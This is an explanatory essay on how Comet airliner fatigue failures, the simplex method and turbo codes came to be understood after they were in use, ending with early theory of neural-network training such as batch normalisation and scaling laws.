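Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, was not convinced, because he thought it unlikely that two aircraft would fail at about 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average. Percy Walker of Farnborough replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress vary by at least nine to one, and these three varied by little more than three to one. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba, partly because investigators had ruled out everything else. Almost nothing was left of the Naples aircraft, so the cause there remains a strong inference.

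Walker's ratio also casts doubt on de Havilland's test. If the company's one specimen was as strong as any Comet, the weakest might last only 2,000 flights, a fifth of the target. But the company had no reason to apply the ratio, because it thought the stress was low.

### Why the overload helped

De Havilland at first rejected the figure of 43,000 psi because it implied a stress of 86,000 psi at twice the working pressure. The metal breaks at about 65,000 psi, yet the test section had survived that pressure. The answer to this objection also explained why the test had been misleading.

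Metal under too much stress stretches before it breaks. The specification for the Comet's alloy guaranteed only that the alloy would resist permanent stretching up to about 45,000 psi. The simplified calculation below assumes that the metal stretches freely at that stress.

1. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corner should carry 86,000 psi. It stretches instead and carries about 45,000.
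2. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back to its old size and squeezes the stretched patch. The stress there drops by the full 86,000 psi, which leaves it at about −41,000, in compression.
3. Each later cycle at working pressure adds 43,000 psi. The corner of the test section therefore went from −41,000 to about 2,000 psi and back. In an aircraft that had never been overloaded, it went from zero to 43,000.

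Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true relief was smaller. But the direction is right, and it fits what Wöhler had found, because the stress still swung by the same amount but no longer had a steady pull added to it. Compression also holds a crack shut. The severe first test had therefore protected the places where cracks would otherwise have started.

Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that an earlier overload might lengthen the specimen's life. He thought 18,000 cycles was a large enough margin to allow for that, and the court found this reasonable given what people knew at the time. Harper had therefore recognised the flaw in the test, but nobody could work out how large it was.

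The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report says the overload only partly explains the test section's long life. The section was also missing some windows, and a stiff bulkhead near the others may have changed the stress around them. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, attributes the long life largely to the overload. The inquiry's caution seems better justified. Ordinary variation could explain why the test section lasted about six times as long as G-ALYU, but probably not why it lasted twenty times as long as the Naples aircraft.

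In 1956 a revised British rule required fatigue tests on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Such a cabin was still not equivalent to an aircraft in service. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) tested another retired Comet, G-ALYR, with cabin pressure alone and no loads on the wings. It lasted about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU before its first failure, and its cracks grew more slowly. They concluded that the usual simplifications in a full-scale test tend to make an aircraft's life look longer than it is.

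### Windows, rivets or workmanship

Atkinson and colleagues found that all sixteen cracks in G-ALYR began at rivet holes, although the stress was about twice as high at the window edges. A Comet 2, which had rounded windows, also cracked at the rivet holes when engineers tested it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*. The popular explanation for the Comet's failures is still that it had square windows. The window corners were fairly tight, with a radius of three inches, and the FAA account blames the stress that built up there.

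The court thought the basic fault was high stress over the whole area around the windows, where any hole or scratch might start a crack. Withey puts more of the blame on manufacturing. De Havilland's workers punched rivets through the skin, which could leave small cracks around the holes, and he identified a probable starter crack 1.5 mm long at the bolt hole in G-ALYP. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports a third analysis, in which an engineer named Swift pointed out that the skin also bent under pressure, so its inner surface was under more stress than gauges on the outside could measure.

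These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Better workmanship would deal with flaws at the holes, while thicker skin would make all the flaws less dangerous. De Havilland promised both. To judge how much each would help, engineers needed to know how fast a flaw of a given size grows under a given stress.

### A law for growing cracks

Physicists had meanwhile explained the slip bands. Layers of atoms slide over each other when a line defect, called a dislocation, moves through the crystal one row of atoms at a time, much as a ruck moves across a carpet. This takes far less force than sliding a whole layer at once. Schütz credits Polanyi with the idea in 1934 and Orowan with applying it to fatigue in 1939. Orowan thought that repeated slip hardens a spot until it can stretch no more and cracks. In his model, cracks grew in jumps, but electron microscopes later showed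 that they grow continuously. Dislocations explain how a crack can start in sound metal, but they were little help to an inspector who had already found a crack.

Fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks make things break, was more useful to inspectors. It goes back to A. A. Griffith's experiments on glass around 1920, which he carried out at Farnborough. In the 1950s the American physicist George Irwin showed that the conditions at the tip of a crack depend on one quantity, the stress intensity. For a simple crack in a wide sheet it is

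$$K=\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress in the sheet and $a$ measures the crack's length. The sheet breaks when $K$ reaches a critical value for the material. In 1963 Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan proposed that the same quantity also governs slow growth:

$$\frac{da}{dN}=C(\Delta K)^m$$

The left side is how much the crack lengthens in one cycle, $\Delta K$ is the swing in stress intensity during that cycle, and $C$ and $m$ are constants for the material.

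The Paris law is itself empirical, since $C$ and $m$ come from measurements. But it uses the right quantity from mechanics, so engineers can measure crack growth in a small sample and apply the result to a whole fuselage. It also accounts for the crack's present length, which an inspector can look for and which Wöhler's curves left out. It came 121 years after the Versailles train crash and 11 years after the Comet first carried passengers.

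Withey fitted the law to cracks that Farnborough had measured in the tank. He got $m=5$ and $C=1.5\times10^{-11}$, with lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals (MPa). Adding up the growth cycle by cycle from a starting length $a_0$ to a final length $a_f$ gives

$$N=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\left(a_0^{-3/2}-a_f^{-3/2}\right)}{C\,\pi^{5/2}\,(\Delta\sigma)^5}$$

For G-ALYP, he used a stress of 128 MPa, a starter crack of 1.5 mm and a final crack length of 165 mm. The calculation gave 1,272 flights, and the aircraft had made 1,290.

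This result is less impressive than it looks because it depends heavily on the stress and the size of the starting flaw. The stress of 128 MPa was calculated, while the general level measured in the tank was only 69 MPa. Because the formula raises stress to the fifth power, the lower figure would make the predicted life 22 times longer. *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (Withey, 1997) estimated the starting flaw at about 0.1 mm, which would give about 74,000 flights in the 2019 formula. The calculation shows that a small manufacturing crack could have destroyed the aircraft when it did, but it doesn't establish how much the rivets contributed to the failure.

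### How often to inspect

The same formula can tell an airline how often to look for cracks. Suppose that inspectors can reliably find a crack once it is 10 mm long. With Withey's figures the bottom of the fraction comes to 9.0, so the flights left at that point are

$$N=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}(1000-15)}{9.0}\approx 73$$

To give inspectors two chances to find the crack before the cabin bursts, the airline would have to inspect at least every 36 flights. G-ALYP made about two flights a day, so it would need an inspection about every two and a half weeks.

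| Length at which inspectors find the crack | Flights left |
|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 1,272 |
| 5 mm | 208 |
| 10 mm | 73 |
| 20 mm | 25 |

A fatigue crack is too small to notice for most of its life. In tank testing, Atkinson and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of that life had passed by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, and the crack-growth formula gives nearly the same share.

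Halving the stress would multiply the flights left by 2⁵, or 32. The airline could then inspect about every 1,100 flights, which shows why thicker skin was worth the extra weight. Inspections help only if someone can see the crack, but in G-ALYP it grew under a reinforcing plate, where Withey says it could not be seen.

### Designing for cracks

The Comet was a "safe-life" design, which its makers expected to retire before significant cracks appeared. Wanhill and colleagues explain that this approach could guarantee safety only if aircraft were retired too early to be economical. From the late 1950s airliner makers turned to "fail-safe" designs, in which if one part breaks, others can carry the load at least until somebody notices the damage. At first the rules didn't require full-scale tests of these designs. Later, regulators exempted some new models because they resembled types that had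 already passed. They no longer allow this practice, called grandfathering.

Most of these changes followed accidents. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, calls structural failures the primary factor in changing the rules and says they often revealed threats that the certifying authorities had not identified. In early 1958, four years after the Comet crashes, fatigue destroyed four American B-47 bombers, a type the Air Force had accepted on static strength alone. According to Lincoln, the Air Force learned from a 1973 fighter crash that a spare load path protects an aircraft only if inspectors find the first broken part before the second one fails.

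The loss of an F-111 in 1969 led to the largest change. Its wing came off because of a flaw in the metal that inspectors had missed. The US Air Force then adopted damage tolerance, in which engineers assume the structure already has a crack in a critical place. They calculate the crack's growth with a law like Paris's, test the calculation, and schedule inspections to catch the crack before it reaches a critical size. In 1977 a Boeing 707, a fail-safe design, lost part of its tail to fatigue while landing. The following year the American regulator revised its fatigue rule for new airliner designs to require a damage-tolerance evaluation wherever practical.

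### What the rules missed

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed on Maui (University of Illinois, *Fatigue Failure Examples*). The aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights.

The failure began in a lap joint, an overlapping seam like the one that had burst in the Brockton boiler. The glue in the joint had failed, so the rivets carried more of the load, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers understood how each crack grew, but they usually calculated the growth of a single crack through otherwise sound metal. Here the metal ahead of each crack was cracked too. When the strips of metal between the holes broke, the short cracks joined into one long one. If rivets are an inch apart, a crack joining eight holes is about 180 mm long, more than the length at which G-ALYP's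 cabin burst.

Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage. Wanhill and colleagues note that the accident also drew attention to corrosion, which a crack-growth law fitted to clean metal does not account for. In 2010 the American regulator adopted a rule requiring manufacturers of large airliners to set a limit, in flights or hours, on how long their evidence about widespread cracking remains valid. An aircraft that reaches that limit must stop flying unless new tests and analysis justify extending the limit.

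## The simplex method and turbo codes: algorithms that worked before they were explained

The crack that destroyed a Comet grew under a plate where no inspector could see it, and anaesthetists still can't watch a drug act on every molecule it touches. An algorithm, by contrast, is a written list of steps, and anyone who runs it can print every number it produces along the way. Even with this access, mathematicians have taken years to explain why some successful algorithms work. The simplex method, which planners have used since 1948, went more than fifty years without a convincing explanation, and specialists still disagree about the ones it has now. For turbo codes, which correct errors in radio signals, a convincing explanation took about eight years.

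### From corner to corner

In 1946 colleagues at the Pentagon challenged the mathematician George Dantzig to find a faster way to plan deployments, training and supplies. Such plans involve thousands of quantities that limit one another. In *Linear Programming*, Dantzig illustrates the difficulty with a much smaller problem, assigning 70 men to 70 posts. There are more than $10^{100}$ ways to do it, so no computer could compare them all.

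Dantzig wrote the goal and every limit as a sum of fixed multiples of the unknown quantities, which is what "linear" means in linear programming. Here is a furniture example from Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025), cut down to two unknowns. A company makes $a$ armoires and $b$ beds a month. An armoire earns 3 units of profit and a bed earns 2. The company can make at most 50 items, of which at most 20 can be armoires:

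$$\text{maximise } 3a+2b \quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b\le 50,\quad a\le 20,\quad a,b\ge 0$$

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, and each move must raise the profit.

1. It starts at $(0,0)$, with no furniture and no profit. Armoires earn more than beds, so it increases $a$ until it reaches the limit, at $(20,0)$. The profit is now 60.
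2. It adds beds until the company is making 50 items, at $(20,30)$. The profit is 120.
3. From there, swapping an armoire for a bed loses 1 and making fewer beds loses 2. Neither neighbouring corner is better, so the method stops.

The method can safely stop at a corner that beats its neighbours because the shape has no dents, so that corner also beats every other plan. Real problems work the same way but have thousands of unknowns, so the shape has thousands of dimensions. Several edges lead upwards from most corners, and the method needs a "pivot rule" to choose between them.

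Anyone can check the answer without retracing the walk. The profit $3a+2b$ equals $2(a+b)+a$. Since $a+b$ is at most 50 and $a$ is at most 20, no plan can earn more than $2\times50+20=120$. A result called duality guarantees that every linear program with a best answer has a short proof of this kind. Dantzig learned of duality in October 1947 from John von Neumann, who worked out much of the theory in front of him in an hour and a half.

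Dantzig at first rejected the simplex method because running around the outside edges "seemed so unpromising". He proposed it in the summer of 1947, but he and his colleagues took nearly a year to realise how good it was. Their group became Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in October 1948, according to INFORMS (2007), the professional society for operations research. The first commercial application came in 1952, when oil companies used the method to blend gasoline. Around the same time, the Bureau of Standards tested it against rival methods, including one of von Neumann's, and it clearly performed best.

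### The walk that visits every corner

The number of steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, note, and that has held since Dantzig's day. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it doesn't have to. They built problems in which the shape is a slightly squashed cube. With two unknowns, a common modern version is

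$$\text{maximise } x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_1\le 1,\quad \tfrac14x_1\le x_2\le 1-\tfrac14x_1$$

The corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac14)$, $(1,\tfrac34)$ and $(0,1)$. The last is the best, and an edge joins it to the first, so the method could reach it in one step. But suppose the pivot rule is to change the first unknown on the list that brings any improvement. Increasing $x_1$ raises $x_2$ a little, so the method starts with $x_1$ and visits all four corners in three steps. With three unknowns it visits all eight corners in seven steps, and with $d$ unknowns it takes $2^d-1$ steps. For 50 unknowns, a computer making a million steps a second would need about 36 years. Mathematicians have since found similarly slow examples for almost every major pivot rule.

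A complete record of the simplex method's steps shows exactly why one run took two steps or seven. It doesn't help much to explain why the problems people actually bring to the method are nearly always easy, because that can't be learned from any single run.

Worst-case analysis also ranked the methods wrongly. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is polynomial time, and slow if it can double with each added unknown, which is exponential. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always solves linear programs in polynomial time. It has never been competitive with the simplex method in practice. A planner who insisted on a mathematical guarantee in 1980 would have chosen the worse tool, which is the kind of mistake LeCun thought researchers had made with neural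 networks. (Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 has a guarantee and does compete.)

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others proved that the simplex method is fast on average when the numbers in the problem are random. But the numbers in real problems, such as scheduling an airline's flights, don't look random, so it was unclear how well these proofs explained the method's speed in practice.

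### A little noise

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a compromise, which they announced in 2001. In the full version of the paper, Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, let an opponent choose the worst problem possible and then change all its numbers by small random amounts. The "smoothed" running time is

$$\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\,T(P+\sigma G)\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is the problem's table of numbers, scaled to a standard size, $G$ is random noise drawn from a bell curve, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $T$ is the time the method takes. The formula gives the worst case when $\sigma$ is zero and becomes the old average case when $\sigma$ is very large, because the noise then swamps the problem. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, its value is polynomial in the number of unknowns, the number of limits and $1/\sigma$.

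Spielman and Teng's intuition was that a walk is slow when it rounds corners of the shape that are almost flat. Such corners need a precise match between several numbers, which random noise usually spoils. SciLogs' *What is smoothed analysis?* quotes Spielman on Teng's image that someone wearing boxing gloves couldn't build a bad example. To turn this intuition into a proof, they used a pivot rule called shadow vertex, which projects the shape onto a plane, like a shadow on a wall, and follows the shadow's outline. The number of steps is then at most the number of corners on the outline, and they showed that noise keeps this number small. Spielman admits that most people use a different version of the simplex method.

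The original bound was polynomial but enormous. In the table, $d$ is the number of unknowns, $n$ is the number of limits, and constant factors are omitted.

| Analysis | Bound on the number of steps | Growth if the noise shrinks to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2001 | $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$ | $10^{60}$ times |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | $\sigma^{-3/2}d^{13/4}(\log n)^{7/4}$ | 1,000 times |
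| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}(\log n)^{7/4}$ | 10 times |

A problem with 10 unknowns and 20 limits has at most 184,756 corners. The 2001 formula gives an upper bound of about $10^{167}$ steps for it, even before counting the noise term. So the theorem could not usefully predict running times, but it showed that the number of steps does not grow exponentially once there is some noise.

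Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts got their improvement by making the algorithm choose part of its shadow plane at random. They also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on $\sigma$ than theirs does, because even the shortest route between two corners can be about $\sigma^{-1/2}$ steps long. That proof requires shapes with a vast number of limits, about $10^{26}$ for ten unknowns and noise of 0.01. Their bound on the number of steps still grows faster than the number of unknowns, while the number of steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that closing this gap is the "North Star" of the research and that nobody is about to do it.

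### What the noise stands for

In the same article Heiko Röglin, a computer scientist at Bonn, called the 2025 result "the first really convincing explanation" of why the method is efficient. Bach and Huiberts were less satisfied, and that October they and two colleagues published a critique of the whole approach. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most real problems fewer than one number in a thousand is nonzero, because each limit involves only a few of the unknowns. Smoothed analysis adds noise to every zero, which produces problems that don't arise in practice. Spielman and Teng had seen this weakness and suggested adding noise only to the nonzero numbers. But even with that change, the rule of changing the first unknown that helps still follows the same exponentially long path on the squashed cube.

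Another common reading of the noise, as errors of measurement or rounding, fits poorly with practice. On that reading, rougher data should make the method faster, but software manuals recommend entering numbers as precisely as possible because rounding can slow the solver down. The numbers in real problems are also more exact than they look. One well-known test problem, PILOT4, has a constraint full of entries such as −15.79081 and 717.562256. Changing these independently by as little as 0.1 per cent makes the original solution violate the limit by 150 per cent on average.

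So Bach and colleagues started from the software, reading the source code of two open solvers, HiGHS and Glop, and the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and talking to developers. They found that all major solvers deliberately add small random amounts to the limits. In the furniture example, the program might replace 50 with 50.0000007. They all also accept an answer that breaks a limit by a tiny amount, commonly about a millionth. Programmers had used random perturbations for years and knew that larger ones tended to work better, but the literature had almost nothing on why. Bach and colleagues proved that, with these perturbations and a well-scaled problem, the expected number of steps is polynomial. Their proof uses noise that solvers actually add, and that noise leaves zeros unchanged.

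This is a much better explanation, though it also simplifies. Their model does exact arithmetic, which no computer running these programs does, and it uses the shadow vertex rule. It also assumes that the shape isn't too wide. They checked this assumption on two public collections of problems. It held for most problems in one collection. The other had wider shapes, though few were extreme.

Anyone could have read the code, but theorists mostly studied the textbook version of the algorithm. They treated the programmers' tricks as incidental and left out one that mattered.

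### What AI proved in November 2026

A proof that a short route always exists could have explained the method's speed. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that, with $n$ limits and $d$ unknowns, getting from one corner to another never takes more than $n-d$ steps. The furniture example has four limits, counting $a\ge0$ and $b\ge0$, and two unknowns, so the conjecture gives a maximum of two steps, which is correct. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape in 43 dimensions, as *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids* (2026) recounts. His example exceeded the conjectured maximum only slightly, so some polynomial might still always bound the distance. *Escaping Degeneracy by Following Shadow Edges* (2026) still listed this as unknown in October 2026.

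On 24 November OpenAI released an AI proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The conjecture said that the number of steps on the shortest route along the edges between any two corners of a polytope is at most a polynomial in its dimension and number of facets. Kalai, who ran an online collaboration on the question in 2010, reports the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). It follows that no pivot rule can make the textbook simplex method polynomial in the worst case, because on some polytopes even the shortest route takes too many steps.

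Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks the proof will hardly affect practice. The smallest shape in the proof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real solvers don't move between exact corners. If anything, the proof helps her side of the argument, because perturbing the limits avoids an obstacle that the textbook method can't. She had not read the proof when she wrote this, but she believed it because a computer had checked it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. This is another case of people trusting a result because it can be checked, whether or not they understand how it was found.

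OpenAI's release also settled the other big question in the field by giving a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming. The number of operations it needs depends only on how many unknowns and limits the problem has, while the number for Khachiyan's method also depends on how many digits the problem's numbers have. This is a major result, but the new algorithm is not the simplex method. AI has settled what can happen to the textbook simplex method in the worst case, but the best explanation of why the everyday version is fast is still the one from 2025.

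### Shannon's limit

Turbo codes appeared 45 years after the general theory of information, which is nearly the reverse of LeCun's order, in which radio and data communication came before the theory. Engineers could use the theory to calculate precisely how well a code could work, but it didn't give them a way to make a code that worked that well.

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The crudest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. This fixes one error in each group of three but triples the message's length. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which some codes let the receiver recover the message almost perfectly and above which none do. His proof used codes chosen at random, which are nearly all good but hopeless to decode at any useful length. Science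 News reports that coding theorists joked about knowing none of the good codes.

Engineers measure a code's shortfall from Shannon's limit in decibels, where 3 decibels is a factor of two in power. Practical codes before 1993 were about 3.5 decibels short, so transmitters used more than twice the power that Shannon's theory required. The 1993 conference paper *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, by Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, reported a code that made one error in 100,000 bits at 0.7 decibels. Half the bits it sent were message, and Shannon's limit for such a code is 0 decibels, so the gap was 0.7. The limit rises to about 0.2 if the transmitter can use only two signal levels, as theirs did, which is why IEEE's *Turbo Codes* gives the gap as 0.5.

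Few people believed the results. Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux came from electronics, not coding theory, and MIT News says they had developed the codes largely by trial and error. *Channel Coding*, a history by Daniel Costello and David Forney, recalls the reaction as "they must have made a 3 dB error". The European Patent Office's *Claude Berrou* adds that many experts at the conference didn't bother to attend the talk. But other laboratories could test the codes by building them, and several confirmed the results within a year. In *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications*, Divsalar and Pollara (1995) confirmed them for NASA's spacecraft links, after filling in details the original paper had left out.

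### Two decoders and one message

The sender transmits the message along with two sets of check bits. One encoder computes the first set from the message in its original order, and another computes the second set from the same message in a shuffled order. Shuffling matters because when a burst of noise ruins several neighbouring bits in one order, those bits are scattered in the other.

The receiver has a decoder for each set of checks. Neither decides outright whether a bit is 0 or 1. Each works with a score, the logarithm of the odds that the bit is 1, so that positive scores favour 1 and independent pieces of evidence add up. Take a bit that was sent as 1 and use some invented numbers:

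1. The noisy signal gives a score of −0.4, which is a 40 per cent chance of a 1. A simple receiver would get this bit wrong.
2. The first decoder compares it with its own checks and the neighbouring bits, and finds new evidence worth +0.9. The score is now +0.5, or 62 per cent.
3. The first decoder passes on only the +0.9. The second decoder adds that to the signal, finds +1.5 from its own checks, and reaches +2.0, or 88 per cent.
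4. It passes its +1.5 back. The first decoder uses that, along with similar news about the other bits, to improve its estimates, and so on for perhaps ten rounds.

Each decoder passes on only new information, so that its own estimates don't come straight back to it and get counted as fresh evidence. But after a few rounds they come back anyway, through other bits. The scores are then no longer independent, so strictly speaking it is a mistake to add them. Berrou and his colleagues could see the estimates settle on the right message, but couldn't derive when that would happen.

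### Following the average message

Part of the answer was already in old papers. Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes at MIT in the early 1960s. Like turbo codes, they have an iterative decoder, but almost everyone had forgotten them. David MacKay arrived at similar codes in the mid-1990s, as did Daniel Spielman, who worked separately and later studied the simplex method. In 1995 Niclas Wiberg showed that turbo codes and LDPC codes belong to one family and that their decoders are versions of one algorithm. Late in his work, he discovered that Michael Tanner had published much of this in 1981.

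In 1998 Robert McEliece, MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that turbo decoding is a case of belief propagation, a method Judea Pearl had developed in the 1980s so that AI programs could combine uncertain evidence. Belief propagation gives exact answers if the links between the quantities form no loops. A turbo code has many loops, so the discovery did not explain why turbo decoding worked.

Density evolution, which Tom Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke set out in general form in 2001, came much closer. It tracks how reliable the messages are on average from one round to the next. The simplest case is the erasure channel, which loses each bit with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise delivers it correctly. The receiver knows which bits are missing. In a (3,6) LDPC code, each bit belongs to three checks, and each check requires its six bits to add up to an even number. Let $x$ be the probability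 that a message from a bit to one of its checks doesn't yet contain the bit's value.

1. A check can work out a missing bit only if it knows the other five. That has probability $(1-x)^5$, so the check fails with probability $1-(1-x)^5$.
2. A bit still has nothing to report to a check if the channel lost it and both its other checks have failed.

Multiplying these gives the value of $x$ in the next round:

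$$x\ \to\ \varepsilon\big(1-(1-x)^5\big)^2$$

At the start $x=\varepsilon$. The table follows $x$ when the channel loses 40 or 45 per cent of the bits.

| Round | 40% lost | 45% lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.357 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 0.356 |

In the 40 per cent column, $x$ falls slowly for ten rounds and then very fast, reaching about one in a million two rounds after the table ends. In the 45 per cent column, the decoder gets stuck. This happens whenever the formula returns some positive $x$ unchanged, which calculus shows first occurs at $\varepsilon\approx0.429$. The formula therefore predicts where decoding fails. Half the bits in this code carry the message, so Shannon's limit is 0.5, and the code falls well short of it.

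Engineers could now design codes by calculation. They could let some bits take part in more checks than others, compute the threshold of each design, and keep the best. *Density Evolution for Asymmetric Memoryless Channels* cites one result of this approach, an LDPC code whose calculated threshold is within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit. A simpler version, tested with blocks of ten million bits, came within 0.04 decibels. *Spatially Coupled Ensembles Universally Achieve Capacity under Belief Propagation* (2012) proved that a chain of linked LDPC codes can reach capacity with this kind of decoder. Trial and error had already come within 0.5 decibels, so there was little power left to save, but engineers no longer had to rely on luck to find a good code.

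The explanation has been less complete for turbo codes themselves. According to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), researchers have exact equations for turbo codes on the erasure channel, but they can follow the averages only by simulation on the ordinary noisy radio channel, which Berrou and his colleagues used.

Researchers explained turbo codes faster than the simplex method, probably because the randomness in coding is real. Engineers can measure the noise on a channel, and they choose how to shuffle the bits. Nobody knows the distribution of the problems that businesses will give a solver, and theorists who study the average behaviour of neural networks don't know the distribution of the training data either.

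### The odd bad case

Density evolution is exact for infinitely long codes, in which messages never loop back to where they started. In a real code, a few bits can share their checks so that every check on one of them also involves another. If the channel loses the whole group, no check can recover any of it, even if the rest of the signal arrives intact. A channel that loses 40 per cent of bits will lose all of a given group of ten about once in 10,000 blocks. Similarly, Spielman and Teng's theorem bounds the simplex method's expected running time after noise is added to a problem, but a particular problem can still take much longer.

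Nobody seems to have been harmed by the use of these algorithms before they were explained. The theory of turbo codes was already in print when Newswise's *Closing in on the Perfect Code* described them as about to go mainstream, roughly a decade after their introduction in 1993. Their first mass use was in third-generation (3G) mobile phones, and the first 3G network opened in Japan in 2001, the year of Richardson and Urbanke's paper. By contrast, people had used the simplex method to plan military supplies and refineries for half a century before Spielman and Teng's explanation.

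In both cases, though, users can tell when the method has failed. A phone network adds a checksum to each block, and if the decoded bits don't match it, the phone requests the block again. A solver that hits a bad case keeps running, so the user can stop it and try another method. When it finishes, duality provides a proof that the answer is the best one, up to the solver's small tolerances, though the proof doesn't show whether the company entered the right limits.

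## Training neural networks: what theory can now predict

Like the simplex method, the algorithms that train neural networks have worked far better than theorists could explain. One way to explain this success would be a general theory of training, like thermodynamics for heat engines. Such theories have begun to make accurate predictions, but researchers have also accepted at least one explanation that turned out to be wrong.

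### The explanation of batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's examples of alchemy, did come with an explanation. The neurons in a network sit in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the one before. Training changes the earlier layers at every step, so the later ones keep receiving numbers with a different average and spread. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this "internal covariate shift" and thought it slowed training, because each layer had to keep readjusting. Their remedy takes a small batch of training examples, finds the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a neuron's values over the batch, and replaces each value $x$ with

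$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{s}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are two numbers the network learns. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, first become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. With this change an image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained a plain image network, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step. The noisy network's layers received less stable inputs than the plain network's, but it trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one. They also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers changed, and found that batch normalisation often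 increased this change.

They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the proposed measure of smoothness settled at the same value with and without batch normalisation, although the normalised network trained faster. They tested this on one kind of network and used all the training data at every step, so some version of the smoothness account may still be correct. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, gave a counterexample to another claim in the 2018 paper, that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point. Ten years after the method appeared, *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network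 Representations* (2025) still found no consensus on how it works.

The mistaken explanation resembles the Navy's belief that acid cured scurvy. It did much less harm, because engineers measure each network's accuracy after training and would notice if the technique stopped working.

### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues, who predicted in April 2026 that a "learning mechanics" would emerge, rely on five kinds of evidence.

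- **Networks simple enough to solve exactly.** If every neuron only multiplies and adds, mathematicians can calculate the whole course of training in some cases. Such a network learns the strongest pattern in its data first, then the next strongest, and real networks often do something similar. Another simplification treats the network's output as a straight-line function of its weights. It gives accurate predictions of test error for networks that behave this way, but their internal features hardly change, so it tends to overestimate how much data ordinary networks need.
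- **Limits.** Physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many molecules, and theorists similarly imagine layers with infinitely many neurons. Depending on how the engineer scales the output, such a network either keeps its initial features almost fixed or learns new ones.
- **Empirical laws.** Some overall quantities, such as average error, follow simple formulas.
- **Rules for settings.** Theory can show how to adjust some of the numbers engineers choose, such as the learning rate, when they change the size of a model.
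- **Behaviour shared by different networks.** Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, though this finding depends on which measure of similarity researchers use.

The third and fourth kinds have produced the most useful results.

### Scaling laws

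A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly.

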